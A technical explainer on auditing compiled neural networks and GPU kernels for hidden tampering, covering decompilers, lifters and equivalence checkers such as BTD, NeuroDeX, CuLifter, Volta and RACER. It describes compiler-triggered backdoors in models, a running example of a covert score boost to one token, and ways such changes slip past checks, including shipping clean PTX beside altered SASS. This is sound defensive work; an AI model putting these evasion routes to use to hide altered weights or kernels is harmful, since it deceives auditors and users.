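llama.cpp keeps its code and its weights in separate files. A deep-learning compiler combines them. It takes a trained network and produces an executable that runs only that network, usually for a camera, phone or other small device. Recovered C code is of little use here, because even a single layer decompiles to dense loops over unnamed arrays. The auditor needs the network's specification: which operations it performs, how they connect, their dimensions and their weights.

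### What a deep-learning compiler does

A network is a graph of operators, which are mathematical functions on arrays of numbers. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with 0. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The developer usually exports the graph in ONNX, a common file format for networks, and gives it to a compiler such as Apache TVM or Facebook's Glow.

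The compiler first simplifies the graph. In operator fusion, it merges neighbouring operators so that the program doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. It also works out in advance anything that doesn't depend on the input. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example that they compiled with TVM:

```
declared network:   ((0.1 × x + 0.3) - 0.1) / √1.0
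compiled network:   0.1 × x + 0.2
```

The two formulas are algebraically the same, but the declared network has two operators and the compiled one has one. An auditor who searched the executable for the constant 0.3 would not find it.

The compiler then arranges each operator's loops and memory, often by searching for the fastest arrangement, and generates machine code. It normally produces one function for each operator or fused group. It may also reorder the weights so that one instruction can load four or eight of them together.

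### How BTD recovers a network

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD ("Bin to DNN"), an early decompiler for such files, built for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. It works on stripped files.

BTD first identifies the operators in each function. It splits the function's instruction names into common fragments, so that `mulps` and `vmulps`, two forms of the same multiplication, look alike, and then passes the fragments to a small neural network. The network can give a function several labels if the compiler has fused operators, or none if the function only does housekeeping such as managing memory.

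To find the connections, BTD runs the executable and records the memory addresses that each function receives. If one function's output address is another's input address, BTD connects them. A single input in the right format is enough, even a meaningless image, because an ordinary network runs all its operators on every input.

The last step recovers dimensions and weights. BTD records the instructions that a function executes and keeps only those that affect the output. For convolutions compiled with Glow, this reduced the average recording from about 12.5 million instructions to 104,000. BTD then runs the remaining instructions symbolically, with memory addresses in place of numbers, to get a formula for one output. For a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 image, the formula is roughly this, with positions in bytes:

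```
output = in[0]×w[0] + in[4]×w[4] + in[12]×w[8] + in[16]×w[12]
```

Each number occupies four bytes. The first two inputs are next to each other and the third is not, so the filter is two numbers wide. Its second row starts 12 bytes after its first, so the image is three numbers wide. The formula uses four inputs, exactly enough for one 2 × 2 filter, so the image has one channel (a colour image usually has three). BTD gets the number of filters by dividing the total number of weights by the number in each filter. It then finds the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step, from this relation:

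```
output height = floor((input height + 2 × padding - filter height) / stride) + 1
```

Once it has the dimensions, BTD copies the weights from memory and puts them in order.

### BTD's results

Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested BTD on 65 executables, which they made from eight networks with eight versions of three compilers. Executables from the third compiler, Microsoft's NNFusion, are easier to decompile because they call a standard library for each operator. The whole set took 60 hours.

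The researchers also rebuilt the recovered networks in PyTorch, compiled them with the original compiler and settings, and ran the old and new executables on the same inputs. The inputs for image classifiers were 100 photographs from different categories. A rebuilt network passed only if its labels and confidence scores matched the original's, apart from negligible rounding differences. The compiler NNFusion could not recompile its two networks, so the researchers tested the PyTorch versions. BTD's output was correct for 59 of the 65 executables.

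All six failures were versions of one image classifier, ResNet18, compiled with TVM:

| | Glow | TVM at O0 | TVM at O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18: operators identified | 100% | 99.8–100% | 98.2–99.7% |
| ResNet18: dimensions correct | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| ResNet18: weights correct | 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Six other networks: dimensions and weights correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt networks that matched | all | all, after automatic repair of ResNet18 | all except ResNet18 |

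At O0, TVM inserted a step that rearranged the input to one convolution, which caused BTD to infer the wrong filter size. BTD's rule that dimensions must be whole numbers exposed the error and triggered a repair. At O3, BTD put about 73,000 weights of another convolution in the wrong order and didn't detect the error. The researchers had to correct the order using the original network.

An auditor has the declared network and could do the same. Sorting both sets of weights would quickly show whether they contain the same values, but the auditor would still have to explain why the order differs.

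### What NeuroDeX adds

BTD's operator classifier was weaker than these results suggest. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeuroDeX* that 57.9% of the classifier's training data for TVM, and 18.3% for Glow, also appeared in the test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, its average accuracy was between 55% and 80% for TVM, depending on the version and optimisation level, and between 73% and 79% for Glow. Once the researchers had corrected the operator labels, the rest of BTD recovered every network they tried.

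NeuroDeX replaces the trained classifier with a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o in the main tests. Functions compiled by TVM begin by checking the shapes of their arguments, so NeuroDeX can read the dimensions from those checks and rule out most operators. The language model then chooses among the remaining operators using Ghidra's decompilation of the function. For fused operators, NeuroDeX follows each extra argument to the first addition or multiplication that uses it.

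NeuroDeX finds many of the settings by trial. For max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small square of an image, it records a real input and output, then simulates different square sizes, strides and paddings until the results match exactly. For average pooling, it uses the language model, which can infer a 7 × 7 square from a multiplication by 0.020408, or 1/49. The model sometimes gets this wrong, and in one case it inferred a 17 × 17 square from 1/169 instead of 13 × 13.

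The tests covered 96 executables from 12 networks. Fifty-four of the executables repeated BTD's combinations of network and compiler. The other 42 included some built with a newer version of TVM, 0.17, and some built for 64-bit ARM processors. NeuroDeX identified 99.2% of operators correctly in executables compiled with TVM and 97.6% in those compiled with Glow. After corrections, some made by hand, the recovered networks reproduced the executables' results on all test inputs, except for one network compiled with Glow. NeuroDeX was about three to thirteen times as fast as BTD, mainly because it avoids symbolic execution.

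Eight of the executables were quantised, meaning that the compiler had stored the weights as integers to save memory and time. NeuroDeX can read the integers, but some of the factors that convert them back to floating-point numbers are hard to separate from other multiplications, so it estimates these factors by training on the executable's outputs. The recovered networks assigned the same label as the executable to 72% of images on average, and to 26.4% in the worst case.

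That may be enough for someone who wants to copy a model, but it is far too low for an audit. The auditor can instead quantise and compile the declared network in the same way, then compare the integers directly.

### Comparing the recovered network with the declared one

This comparison is easier than for general software because operators have exact mathematical definitions. A C function can do almost anything, whereas a network in the ONNX format is built from a set of 163 operators. A convolution computes the same weighted sum however the compiler arranges its loops. Liu, Yuan and colleagues extracted nearly the same formula for a convolution from Glow's machine code and from TVM's at optimization levels O0 and O3, although the instructions were very different. It also helps that most of the information in a network is in its weights, which remain in the executable as data. BTD recovered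 all 138 million weights of the image classifier VGG16 from executables produced by both compilers.

To check the recovered network against the declared one, the auditor should compile the declared network with the same compiler version, settings and saved autotuning choices, recover a specification from that executable too, and compare the two specifications. This is better than comparing the networks directly line by line, because fusion changes both the operators and the weights. ResNet18, for example, had 19,200 fewer parameters at optimisation level O3 than at O0, probably because the compiler had merged its batch normalisation operators, which rescale the numbers between layers, into the convolutions before them.

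If the developer had put an extra 0.5 for token 31,000 in the weights, an audit of llama.cpp's code would miss it. With a compiled model, the auditor would find one number that differs from its counterpart in the rebuilt copy. But the recovery has to be exact, because an error rate of 0.1% in VGG16 would affect 138,000 weights, and the auditor could easily miss a single altered one among them.

A change in the code would be harder to find than a change in the weights. BTD assumes that an ordinary compiler produced the file, and for a convolution it analyses only one pass through the outermost loop. If somebody had edited the machine code to add 0.5 only on a later pass, the addition would be missing from BTD's formula and from the recovered network. The rebuild test might also miss it, because even if the 100 photographs were a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a different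 result on up to 3% of such images.

An auditor also needs to check the functions without an operator label. TVM's O3 executables for ResNet18 contained 204 functions on average, but the network has only 69 operators. BTD leaves the unlabelled functions out of its specification, so an auditor who checked only the recovered network would miss most of the functions in the file. The unlabelled functions are ordinary code, and the auditor can compare them with those in the rebuilt executable.

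### Transformers and other designs

Nearly all of these results concern image classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a successful recovery of a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, from a standalone compiled executable. Li and colleagues give two reasons. They knew of no mature way to compile language models into such executables for small devices, since inference engines usually load the weights separately. Compilers also split a transformer's attention step, which relates each token to the others, into several simpler operators, so the graph is harder to reconstruct.

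Some programs for small devices also read the network from a separate file, much as llama.cpp does. They contain one general function for each type of operator, so their code reveals little about the network's structure. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues) identifies operators from their numerical inputs and outputs, using classifiers trained on 1.2 million artificial examples. In tests on networks running on two circuit boards, between 92% and 100% of the recovered structures were identical to the originals, depending on the network and board. NeuroScope does not recover weights or support transformer blocks. An operator that added 0.5 to one number in 32,000 would probably still get its usual label.

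The closest result for transformers is in *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, Zen, takes a snapshot of a computer's memory while a Python program is running a network. It extracts the network and the Python code behind each layer, finds the most similar model in a library of seven, and lists any added or changed functions. It then applies those changes to a copy of the library model. Zen recovered runnable versions of all 21 models in the test, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and nanoGPT. For the Llama models, the researchers judged success by whether the text generated from 100 samples looked reasonable, which would not reveal a small change to one token's score.

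Zen also showed that a list of standard operators can be incomplete. Thirteen of the 14 customised models could not run from an ONNX description alone because they used layers that ONNX doesn't define. An auditor needs the code for those layers as well as the graph.

Zen might help check the Python part of vLLM by showing whether the code in memory matches the published files. It relies on how Python stores functions in memory, so it can't yet do the same for compiled C++ such as llama.cpp. Oygenblik and colleagues only outline how someone might extend it.

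### When compilation changes the network's behaviour

A compiled network can behave differently from its source even if nobody has tampered with it. The exception in NeuroDeX's results was Inception, an image classifier compiled with Glow. The recovered network matched the uncompiled original on every test image but gave the same label as the executable for only 96.4% of them. Li and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to precision lost in compilation.

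Chen and colleagues studied the problem more generally. Besides semantic equivalence, they used two weaker standards. Decision equivalence requires a compiled classifier to give the same label as the original on every input, though the scores may differ. Observable decision equivalence requires this only on tested inputs.

Researchers compiled three networks with TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's compiler, for a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 inputs through each version. The labels always matched, but the scores differed slightly for every combination of network, compiler and processor, by about a millionth or less. The compilers therefore met only the weakest standard, which requires the same labels but not identical scores.

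Such small differences can still change the label when two labels have nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found input patterns that changed the prediction after compilation in 31 of them, though nobody had designed the models to do this. They also showed that somebody could do it deliberately, by building a network that behaves normally until an unmodified compiler processes it. Four tools for detecting hidden behaviour found nothing wrong with the uncompiled versions.

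Reviewing the uncompiled model is therefore not enough, even if the developer is honest about which model it is. Rebuilding it doesn't help, because the same compiler would make the same change to the auditor's copy. A network recovered into PyTorch may not show the change either, as happened with Inception.

The auditor should run behavioural tests on the shipped executable, using the same type of hardware as its users. When testing a server such as vLLM, the auditor should leave PyTorch's compiler on. The auditor should also compare the final labels or tokens as well as the scores, because a difference in scores small enough to pass as rounding error can change the answer.

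## Recovering and checking GPU kernels

On a GPU server, kernels do most of a model's arithmetic, and the decompilers in the earlier sections handle only CPU code. An auditor who has traced every C++ function to its source therefore still has to check the kernels. Here is a GPU version of the altered `apply_temperature`:

```c
__global__ void apply_temperature(float *scores, int n, float t) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
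    if (i < n) {
        float s = scores[i];
        if (t > 0.0f) s = s / t;
        if (i == 31000) s = s + 0.5f;   // not in the declared source
        scores[i] = s;
    }
}
```

The GPU starts a separate thread for each score, so there is no loop. It runs threads in groups called blocks, and each thread computes its position *i* from its block number and its place within the block. With 256 threads to a block, 32,000 scores need 125 blocks. Counting from 0, thread 24 of block 121 handles token 31,000, and only that thread adds 0.5.

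### From CUDA to SASS

NVIDIA's compiler, nvcc, separates the GPU code from the CPU code and translates the GPU code into PTX. PTX is fairly readable for a low-level language because every value has a declared type and there is no limit on the number of registers. Other kernel languages can also compile to PTX. For example, Triton's compiler can generate it from kernels written in Python, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*.

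Next, NVIDIA's ptxas turns the PTX into SASS for one generation of GPU. According to *CuAsmRL* (2025), it is the only tool that can do this. It assigns the values to physical registers and discards most of the type information. Finally, nvcc packs the SASS for one or more GPU generations into a "fat binary" inside the program file, often with the PTX alongside.

NVIDIA supplies tools that extract SASS and print it as text, but its manual gives little more than a name and a short description for each instruction. In *NVLift*, Wan, Tan and Tian (2026) worked out the details partly by experiment. They paused a GPU program in a debugger, put chosen numbers in the registers, ran one instruction and checked which registers had changed.

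NVIDIA's disassembler can also leave information out of the text it prints. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, found different 128-bit instructions that it prints identically. In one library for NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the printed text omits part of an instruction that synchronises threads, although a bit in the machine code records it. NVIDIA has no public assembler for its recent data-centre GPUs, so Gai built one by learning the encoding from existing files. This assembler turned the disassembled code of 3,225 GPU files back into exactly the original bytes. An auditor who compares shipped SASS with a rebuild should therefore compare the bytes first, and use the printed text only to understand the differences.

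### Code compiled at run time

When a program launches a kernel, the GPU driver looks in the file for SASS that suits the GPU. If there is none, the driver compiles the file's PTX on the spot (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025, *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*). This lets an old program run on a new GPU, but the machine code that runs was never in the shipped file. The auditor can compile the same PTX with ptxas, though the driver's built-in compiler may be a different version and produce different SASS.

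The vLLM package contains neither PTX nor SASS for kernels from torch.compile, so an auditor has even less to check. The auditor can run the generator on the same type of GPU with the same model and settings and compare the resulting kernels with the operator's cache, but a match covers only the machine that cache came from.

Wan and colleagues note that developers sometimes ship SASS without PTX to protect their intellectual property or to make the file smaller. The auditor then has to work from the SASS alone.

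### How CuLifter lifts a kernel

CuLifter, by Zhao and colleagues, translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate language in three stages. Existing tools can then analyse the result or compile it for an ordinary CPU.

It starts with control flow. A CPU program usually handles a condition by jumping over some instructions, whereas SASS can attach a condition to almost any single instruction. The extra line in `apply_temperature` would probably become something like this:

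```
ISETP.EQ.AND P1, PT, R0, 0x7918, PT     set P1 if i is 31,000
@P1 FADD R5, R5, 0.5                    add 0.5 only if P1 is set
```

CuLifter rewrites the addition as a choice between two values, the old score plus 0.5 if P1 is set and the old score otherwise. It also fills in registers that the printed text leaves out. For example, an instruction that loads 64 bits into R4 also overwrites R5, and one matrix instruction on Hopper GPUs is printed with four registers but uses 164. A tool that missed one of these registers could connect a calculation to the wrong value without reporting an error.

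CuLifter then looks for instruction patterns, because NVIDIA's compiler splits some operations into several instructions. For example, subtracting one 64-bit integer from another takes two 32-bit steps with a borrow passed between them. CuLifter compares the code with a list of templates and marks or merges the sequences that match. It does this before working out types, since it might otherwise treat the borrow as a separate integer.

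Recovering types is the hardest part. CPUs keep most floating-point numbers and integers in separate registers, but SASS uses the same registers for both, and LLVM code must state a type for every value. CuLifter begins by allowing every type for every value and then narrows the choice:

1. An instruction that works on only one type settles the question. `FADD` adds single-precision numbers, so its inputs and result must be single precision.
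2. Instructions that merely move data pass type information from one value to another.
3. If two instructions need the same value to have different types, CuLifter keeps the type that the value had when the program computed it. At the conflicting instruction it inserts a bitcast, which reads the same 32 bits as another type without changing them.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with register R25 in a compiled call to `rsqrt()`, which calculates 1/√*x*:

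| Instruction | Type it needs in R25 | What CuLifter does |
|---|---|---|
| `FADD` adds 0.00000001 and puts the sum in R25 | single precision | records the type |
| `MUFU.RSQ` approximates 1/√R25 | single precision | nothing, since the types agree |
| `IADD3` subtracts 0xd000000 from R25 | 32-bit integer | inserts a bitcast |
| `FMUL` multiplies R25 by the approximation | single precision | uses the original value |

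Suppose R25 holds 1.0. Its bits, read as an integer, are 1,065,353,216, and subtracting 0xd000000 (218,103,808) leaves 847,249,408. If a lifter instead converted the number to an integer, as C does when a program assigns a `float` to an `int`, the subtraction would start from 1 and give −218,103,807, and the program would continue with that wrong number.

### How well lifting works

CuLifter produced valid LLVM code for all 11,977 kernels in eight collections. "Valid" means only that the code obeys LLVM's rules, so this figure is closer to a measure of recompilability than of correctness. To test behaviour, Zhao and colleagues compiled the lifted kernels for a CPU, imitated the GPU's threads in software and compared the results with the original kernels'. They could test only 3,584 kernels this way, because the others had no output they could inspect or the original crashed on the inputs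 they made up. Of the kernels tested, 3,452 (96.3%) passed, which is 29% of all the kernels lifted.

Integer results had to match exactly. Floating-point results could differ by one part in 100,000 in single precision and by 1% in half precision, but the researchers required bit-identical results for cuBLAS and cuDNN. The 1% tolerance would be too loose for an audit, because on a score of 60 it allows an error of 0.6, which is enough to hide the extra 0.5.

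A pass may also be weaker evidence for matrix multiplication than for other work. GPUs do most matrix multiplication on tensor cores, which are circuits built for small matrix products. The paper's list of CPU substitutes describes the substitute for tensor-core instructions as "correct for lane 0". Lane 0 is apparently the first of the 32 threads that carry out such an instruction together.

The researchers also ran CuLifter without type recovery, treating every value as an integer. On 229 open-source test programs, the pass rate fell from 100% to 13.1%, and most failures were crashes. The result was the same when they kept the types that single instructions reveal but stopped passing them along, even though passing types along settles only 3.8% of values across the full set of kernels. A few wrong types are apparently enough to break most kernels. Turning off the pattern stage changed no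 results, so its main benefit is more readable output.

Of these 11,977 kernels, 10,484 came from the closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN, so they have no published source to match. An auditor can check that the developer shipped the same library file that NVIDIA distributes, which rules out tampering by the developer but not by NVIDIA. To check further, the auditor would have to compare each lifted kernel with the mathematical definition of its operation, if the licence allows lifting. Matrix multiplication has a short definition, which makes this more practical, but the comparison would not explain every instruction in the library.

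### Decompiling kernels into readable code

LLVM code is still hard for a person to read. JEB, a commercial reverse-engineering tool, has an experimental decompiler for SASS, described in PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU’s SASS code*. Wan and colleagues instead passed their lifted code to the CPU decompiler RetDec, which turned it into C-like code.

PtxDec, which Sun, Tang and colleagues present in *Enhancing LLM to Decompile Optimized PTX to Readable CUDA for Tensor Programs* (2025), uses a language model to decompile PTX into CUDA. They first tried three existing models, including GPT-4o, which tended to translate one instruction at a time. On complicated passages, the models sometimes wrote a placeholder comment instead of code. In an audit, such a comment could replace the extra addition.

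These kernels are hard to decompile partly because compilers unroll their loops into long runs of near-identical instructions. PtxDec folds these repetitions back into loops before passing the code to the model. Training examples were also scarce, so Sun and colleagues used machine-learning compilers to generate many versions of the same calculations, which gave them 400,000 matched pairs of CUDA and PTX kernels. The trained models produced functionally correct code 2.3 to 3.1 times as often as the baseline models.

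PtxDec could help an auditor understand an unfamiliar kernel, but it isn't a good basis for a verdict, for the same reasons that LLM decompilers for CPU code aren't. An auditor who already has the PTX can also check that PTX directly with a more reliable method.

### How Volta proves two kernels equivalent

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, an equivalence checker that shares its name with an NVIDIA GPU generation. It takes the PTX of two kernels and runs both on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. It then checks whether the formulas are equal.

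Their main example is softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. For three scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the ordinary version computes:

```
y(a) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)
```

FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up transformers, needs a version that reads the scores one at a time. This "online" softmax keeps the largest score so far, *m*, and a running total, *d*. Whenever *m* changes, it rescales the total:

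```
after a:   m1 = a             d1 = 1
after b:   m2 = max(m1, b)    d2 = d1 × e^(m1-m2) + e^(b-m2)
after c:   m3 = max(m2, c)    d3 = d2 × e^(m2-m3) + e^(c-m3)
result:    y(a) = e^(a-m3) / d3
```

With scores of 1, 3 and 2, the ordinary version adds 2.718, 20.086 and 7.389 to get 30.193, and the first probability is 2.718/30.193, or 0.090. The online version ends with *m* = 3 and *d* = 1.503, and the first probability is 0.1353/1.503, which is also 0.090.

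To prove that they always agree, Volta works with the formulas. Since *m1* is *a*, *d2* equals *e*^(*a*−*m2*) + *e*^(*b*−*m2*). Multiplying that by *e*^(*m2*−*m3*) cancels *m2*, so the final total is:

```
d3 = e^(a-m3) + e^(b-m3) + e^(c-m3)
```

The two results are equal if cross-multiplying gives the same thing on both sides:

```
e^a × d3                        =  e^(2a-m3) + e^(a+b-m3) + e^(a+c-m3)
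e^(a-m3) × (e^a + e^b + e^c)    =  e^(2a-m3) + e^(a+b-m3) + e^(a+c-m3)
```

The formulas match for any scores, whichever is largest. If a kernel left out the rescaling, *m2* would remain in one formula and the check would fail. A test with the largest score first would miss that mistake, because *m* never changes and every rescaling factor is 1.

Driscoll and colleagues proved that comparing terms in this way is enough to decide whether two sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials are equal on every input. They are equal only if, for each exponent, the polynomials in front of the exponential are the same. The general-purpose solver Z3 could not decide the formulas for full FlashAttention kernels. Volta checked each of these kernels against a plain version in under three minutes, for one attention head with 16 queries and 512 keys. It also verified matrix multiplications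 and a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds.

In the ordinary softmax kernel, each thread calculates one exponential and writes it to memory shared by the whole block. The threads then wait for one another at a barrier before adding up the exponentials. Without the barrier, a thread could read a value before another thread had written it, which is called a data race. Volta runs each thread up to the barrier, records what it reads and writes, and reports any conflict. If there is none, a theorem that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Agda guarantees that the threads produce the same formulas in whatever order they run. Volta found races in the last three kernels of a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding numbers quickly.

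### What Volta assumes

Volta needs the number of threads and the size of every array in advance. Conditions and memory addresses can't depend on the data, which rules out kernels that sort scores or select the top few. Volta also doesn't support some operations, including square roots.

Volta treats numbers as exact reals to ignore rounding differences, but this can also hide larger differences. Single precision can't hold *e*^100, so on a real GPU the ordinary softmax kernel turns a score of 100 into infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. The online version subtracts the largest score first and gives the right answer. Volta proves the two equivalent, even though replacing the online version with the ordinary one would change the program's behaviour on large scores.

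Volta's most serious limitation for an audit is that it compares only block 0 of each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way. In the running example, block 0 handles tokens 0 to 255. The altered kernel computes the same formulas as the declared one for these tokens, so Volta would report the two kernels as equivalent. An auditor would have to check all 125 blocks, which Driscoll and colleagues say is easy to do in parallel but could take too much computation for very large models.

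### Bugs that differential testing misses

RACER, by Vu and Tan, also turns PTX into exact formulas, but it runs every block and can follow a calculation through several kernels in a row. RACER found 82 bugs in 2,408 production kernels. Volta detected nine of them, and unsupported instructions stopped it in 41 cases.

Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by the main reason a test could miss them. They also judged which bugs an ideal differential tester could find. Such a tester would have a correct reference, a launch configuration that triggers the bug and enough time to try every possible input.

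| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester finds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a rare input value | 7 | 7 | a kernel keeps an input exactly equal to a threshold |
| The result depends on something that the test never varies | 11 | 0 | a kernel adds its sum to memory that nobody set to zero |
| The kernel writes outside its output | 6 | 0 | a kernel writes 4,096 results into space for 64 |
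| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | 0 | a kernel adds a constant instead of subtracting it |
| Other reasons, such as untested settings or data races | 52 | 40 | a kernel combines the wrong pairs of numbers |

The six errors below tolerance are the most troublesome because more tests would not reveal them. The kernel in the table stores 1/√(*v* + ε), where *v* is a variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover *v*, it should square the stored number, take the reciprocal and subtract ε, but it adds ε and gets *v* + 2ε. If *v* is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the result is 0.002% too large, which a test would accept as rounding. In exact arithmetic the difference is 2ε for every input, so RACER reports it.

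Values left in memory by an earlier kernel could also act as a deliberate trigger. A test that runs one kernel in a fresh process could miss it, because that memory will often contain zeros. RACER treats uninitialised memory as unknown, so it covers every value the memory could contain.

RACER reproduced one known bug in vLLM, in a kernel that encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Some models pair neighbouring numbers, and others pair each number in the first half of the list with one in the second half. vLLM used the second arrangement for a model that needed the first. With four numbers, *x0* to *x3*, and *c* and *s* for the cosine and sine of the angle, the first outputs were:

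```
vLLM's kernel:     c × x0 - s × x2
correct kernel:    c × x0 - s × x1
difference:        s × (x1 - x2)
```

RACER then looks for an input that makes the difference non-zero. Setting *s* and *x1* to 1 and *x2* to 0 gives a difference of 1, which proves that the kernels are not equivalent.

### Shape reduction

A kernel can have thousands of outputs, and simplifying a formula for each takes a long time. Most of these formulas differ only in which inputs they use. RACER therefore proves that the two kernels agree on one representative output, and reuses the proof for any other output whose formulas in both kernels can be obtained by the same renaming of inputs. Vu and Tan call this shape reduction, although it doesn't shrink the arrays.

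In the clean `apply_temperature` kernel with the temperature fixed at 0.7, the formula for token 0 is *x0*/0.7. Renaming *x0* to *x1* gives the formula for token 1, and the same works for every other token, so one proof should cover all 32,000. In the altered kernel, token 31,000's formula has an extra 0.5, so renaming the variable in token 0's formula cannot produce it. RACER would have to examine that output separately and would find a difference of exactly 0.5.

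For one kernel with 8,192 outputs, shape reduction needed 16 proofs and finished in 71 seconds, while checking every output separately had found no answer after ten minutes. The average gain was smaller, with the mean time across 40 equivalent kernels falling from 14.5 seconds to 6.0.

A verdict applies only to the array sizes and launch settings used in the check, so a check on 1,000 scores would miss the change, just as a test on 1,000 scores does.

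### Unknown verdicts and refusals

RACER returns "Equivalent", "Inequivalent" with an input that shows the difference, or "Unknown". It first uses a computer algebra program to try to simplify the difference between two formulas to zero. If that fails, RACER tries specific inputs in exact arithmetic, which can prove that the formulas differ but not that they are equal. Z3 then searches for a difference at values that random inputs would rarely reach. If none of these steps settles the question, RACER returns "Unknown".

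| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one setting, with no warning in any other | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug: a difference, an Unknown verdict, or a race or memory warning | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time without a decision | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER refused to run the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

Vu and Tan found six of the 82 bugs by reading the code of kernels that received an Unknown verdict, though the verdict itself is not evidence of a bug. A dishonest developer could write a change in a form that is hard to simplify, so an auditor should treat these kernels as unchecked and read them.

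Refusals are a bigger gap. RACER stops when a kernel contains an unsupported integer operation, an address depends on the data, or threads synchronise in a way it can't model. An auditor would have to test about a fifth of kernels like these instead.

RACER could still be very useful for code compiled at run time. It accepts Triton as well as CUDA and PTX. Vu and Tan recorded the launch settings of their kernels from real runs. An auditor could likewise collect the kernels that torch.compile generates on one machine, record their launch settings from real runs, and check the kernels against plain implementations of the same operations.

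### The step from PTX to SASS

Volta and RACER check PTX, but the GPU runs SASS. If a fat binary contains both, the driver uses the SASS whenever it is compatible with the GPU. A developer could therefore ship clean PTX alongside SASS that adds 0.5 to token 31,000, and both checkers would examine code that most users' GPUs never run.

SASS can also differ from the compiler's output for legitimate reasons. Gai describes how CuAsmRL reorders the SASS of finished kernels, speeding up a set of language-model kernels by an average of 9%. No compiler would reproduce such a kernel from its PTX. An assembler like Gai's makes this kind of editing easier, whether for speed or tampering.

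PTX doesn't fully determine a kernel's results either. Its manual doesn't specify the order of additions or the rounding in tensor-core operations. Valpey and colleagues found that one PTX matrix instruction ran on the tensor cores of older GPUs, but became ordinary multiplications and additions on the newer Ampere generation, with different rounding. For functions such as sine, NVIDIA generally publishes only a limit on the error, according to *SFU-Sim* (Xie and Su, 2026).

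The simplest way to check the shipped SASS against the declared source is to compile that source with the same version of ptxas and compare the two SASS outputs. If the auditor trusts ptxas, a match shows that the shipped SASS is what ptxas generates from that source. The auditor then needs to lift only the kernels that don't match.

NVLift, a tool by Wan and colleagues, has come closest to checking SASS against its source by lifting. It translates SASS into LLVM code, recompiles that code for the GPU, and runs the result alongside a separate build of the original CUDA source. This is nearly the comparison an auditor needs, but on a small scale. NVLift handles 47 instructions on one GPU generation. It lifted 11 kernels, and the researchers confirmed five of them by testing rather than proof.

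An auditor could go further by combining a lifter with an equivalence checker. LLVM can generate PTX, so the auditor could in principle lift shipped SASS with CuLifter, convert the result to PTX and use RACER to compare it with the PTX from the declared source. Nobody appears to have published such an attempt. The main obstacle is probably that RACER treats a floating-point number as an exact real, which has no bits to read as an integer. CuLifter found conflicting types like those in R25 for 3.7% of values. RACER recognises some routines that manipulate bits, such as the one for logarithms, but only in their PTX form.

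Integer division, for example, could be hard to check. Its SASS code starts from the GPU's approximate reciprocal, which is off by about three units in the last binary place. The later instructions depend on that error, and Zhao and colleagues had to copy it in their CPU simulation because an exact reciprocal gave wrong answers. A checker that works in exact arithmetic would need to recognise the whole instruction sequence as a division, or it could report a difference that doesn't exist.

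The alternative is to model the GPU's arithmetic bit for bit. Xie and Su built models of NVIDIA's special functions, including the reciprocal, and compared them with three GPUs on every single-precision input, about 4.3 billion for each function, and found no mismatches. Valpey and colleagues wrote a formal model of the tensor cores in three GPU generations, in a form that a solver can use. With models like these, a checker could compare the shipped SASS with SASS rebuilt from the declared source, as with CPU code.

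## What AI agents add to reverse engineering

With the methods described so far, the auditor has to choose a function, prepare inputs for it, work out why a comparison failed and decide what to try next. AI agents can now do much of this. An agent is a language model that runs software tools in a loop, using the output of each command to choose the next one.

### How an agent examines a function

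An LLM decompiler makes a single pass over a function, with no way to check a guess. An agent that received the O2 build of the altered `apply_temperature` could go further:

1. Decompile the function at address 401190 with Ghidra and notice the comparison with 0x7918, which is 31,000.
2. Read the constant that the next addition uses from the file's data section, and find that it is 0.5.
3. Write a short program that calls the shipped function and the compiled declared source on the same 31,001 scores.
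4. Run the program and find a difference of 0.5 in the last score.
5. Pause the shipped function in a debugger before and after the addition, to confirm that this instruction causes the difference.
6. Report the address, the input and both results.

The auditor can repeat step 4 without trusting the model. If the agent reports no difference, the auditor has no such result to repeat and has to judge how thoroughly the agent looked.

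Some of the repair systems covered earlier, such as SymDec, also run code and return the results to a model, but they follow a fixed sequence. An agent can choose its own steps, which helps with unfamiliar programs but lets it skip a check or stop too soon.

Lewis, in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes a simple loop in which an agent decompiles old video games one function at a time. The agent writes C for the function and compares the compiled result with the original machine code. If they match, it saves the code and checks that the whole project still builds. If it makes no progress after ten attempts, it is supposed to log the function as difficult and stop, though this limit worked only partly. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* argues that such projects suit agents because the compiler, a fixed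 build environment and a tool for comparing object files let the agent check its work repeatedly.

### SRE-Bench

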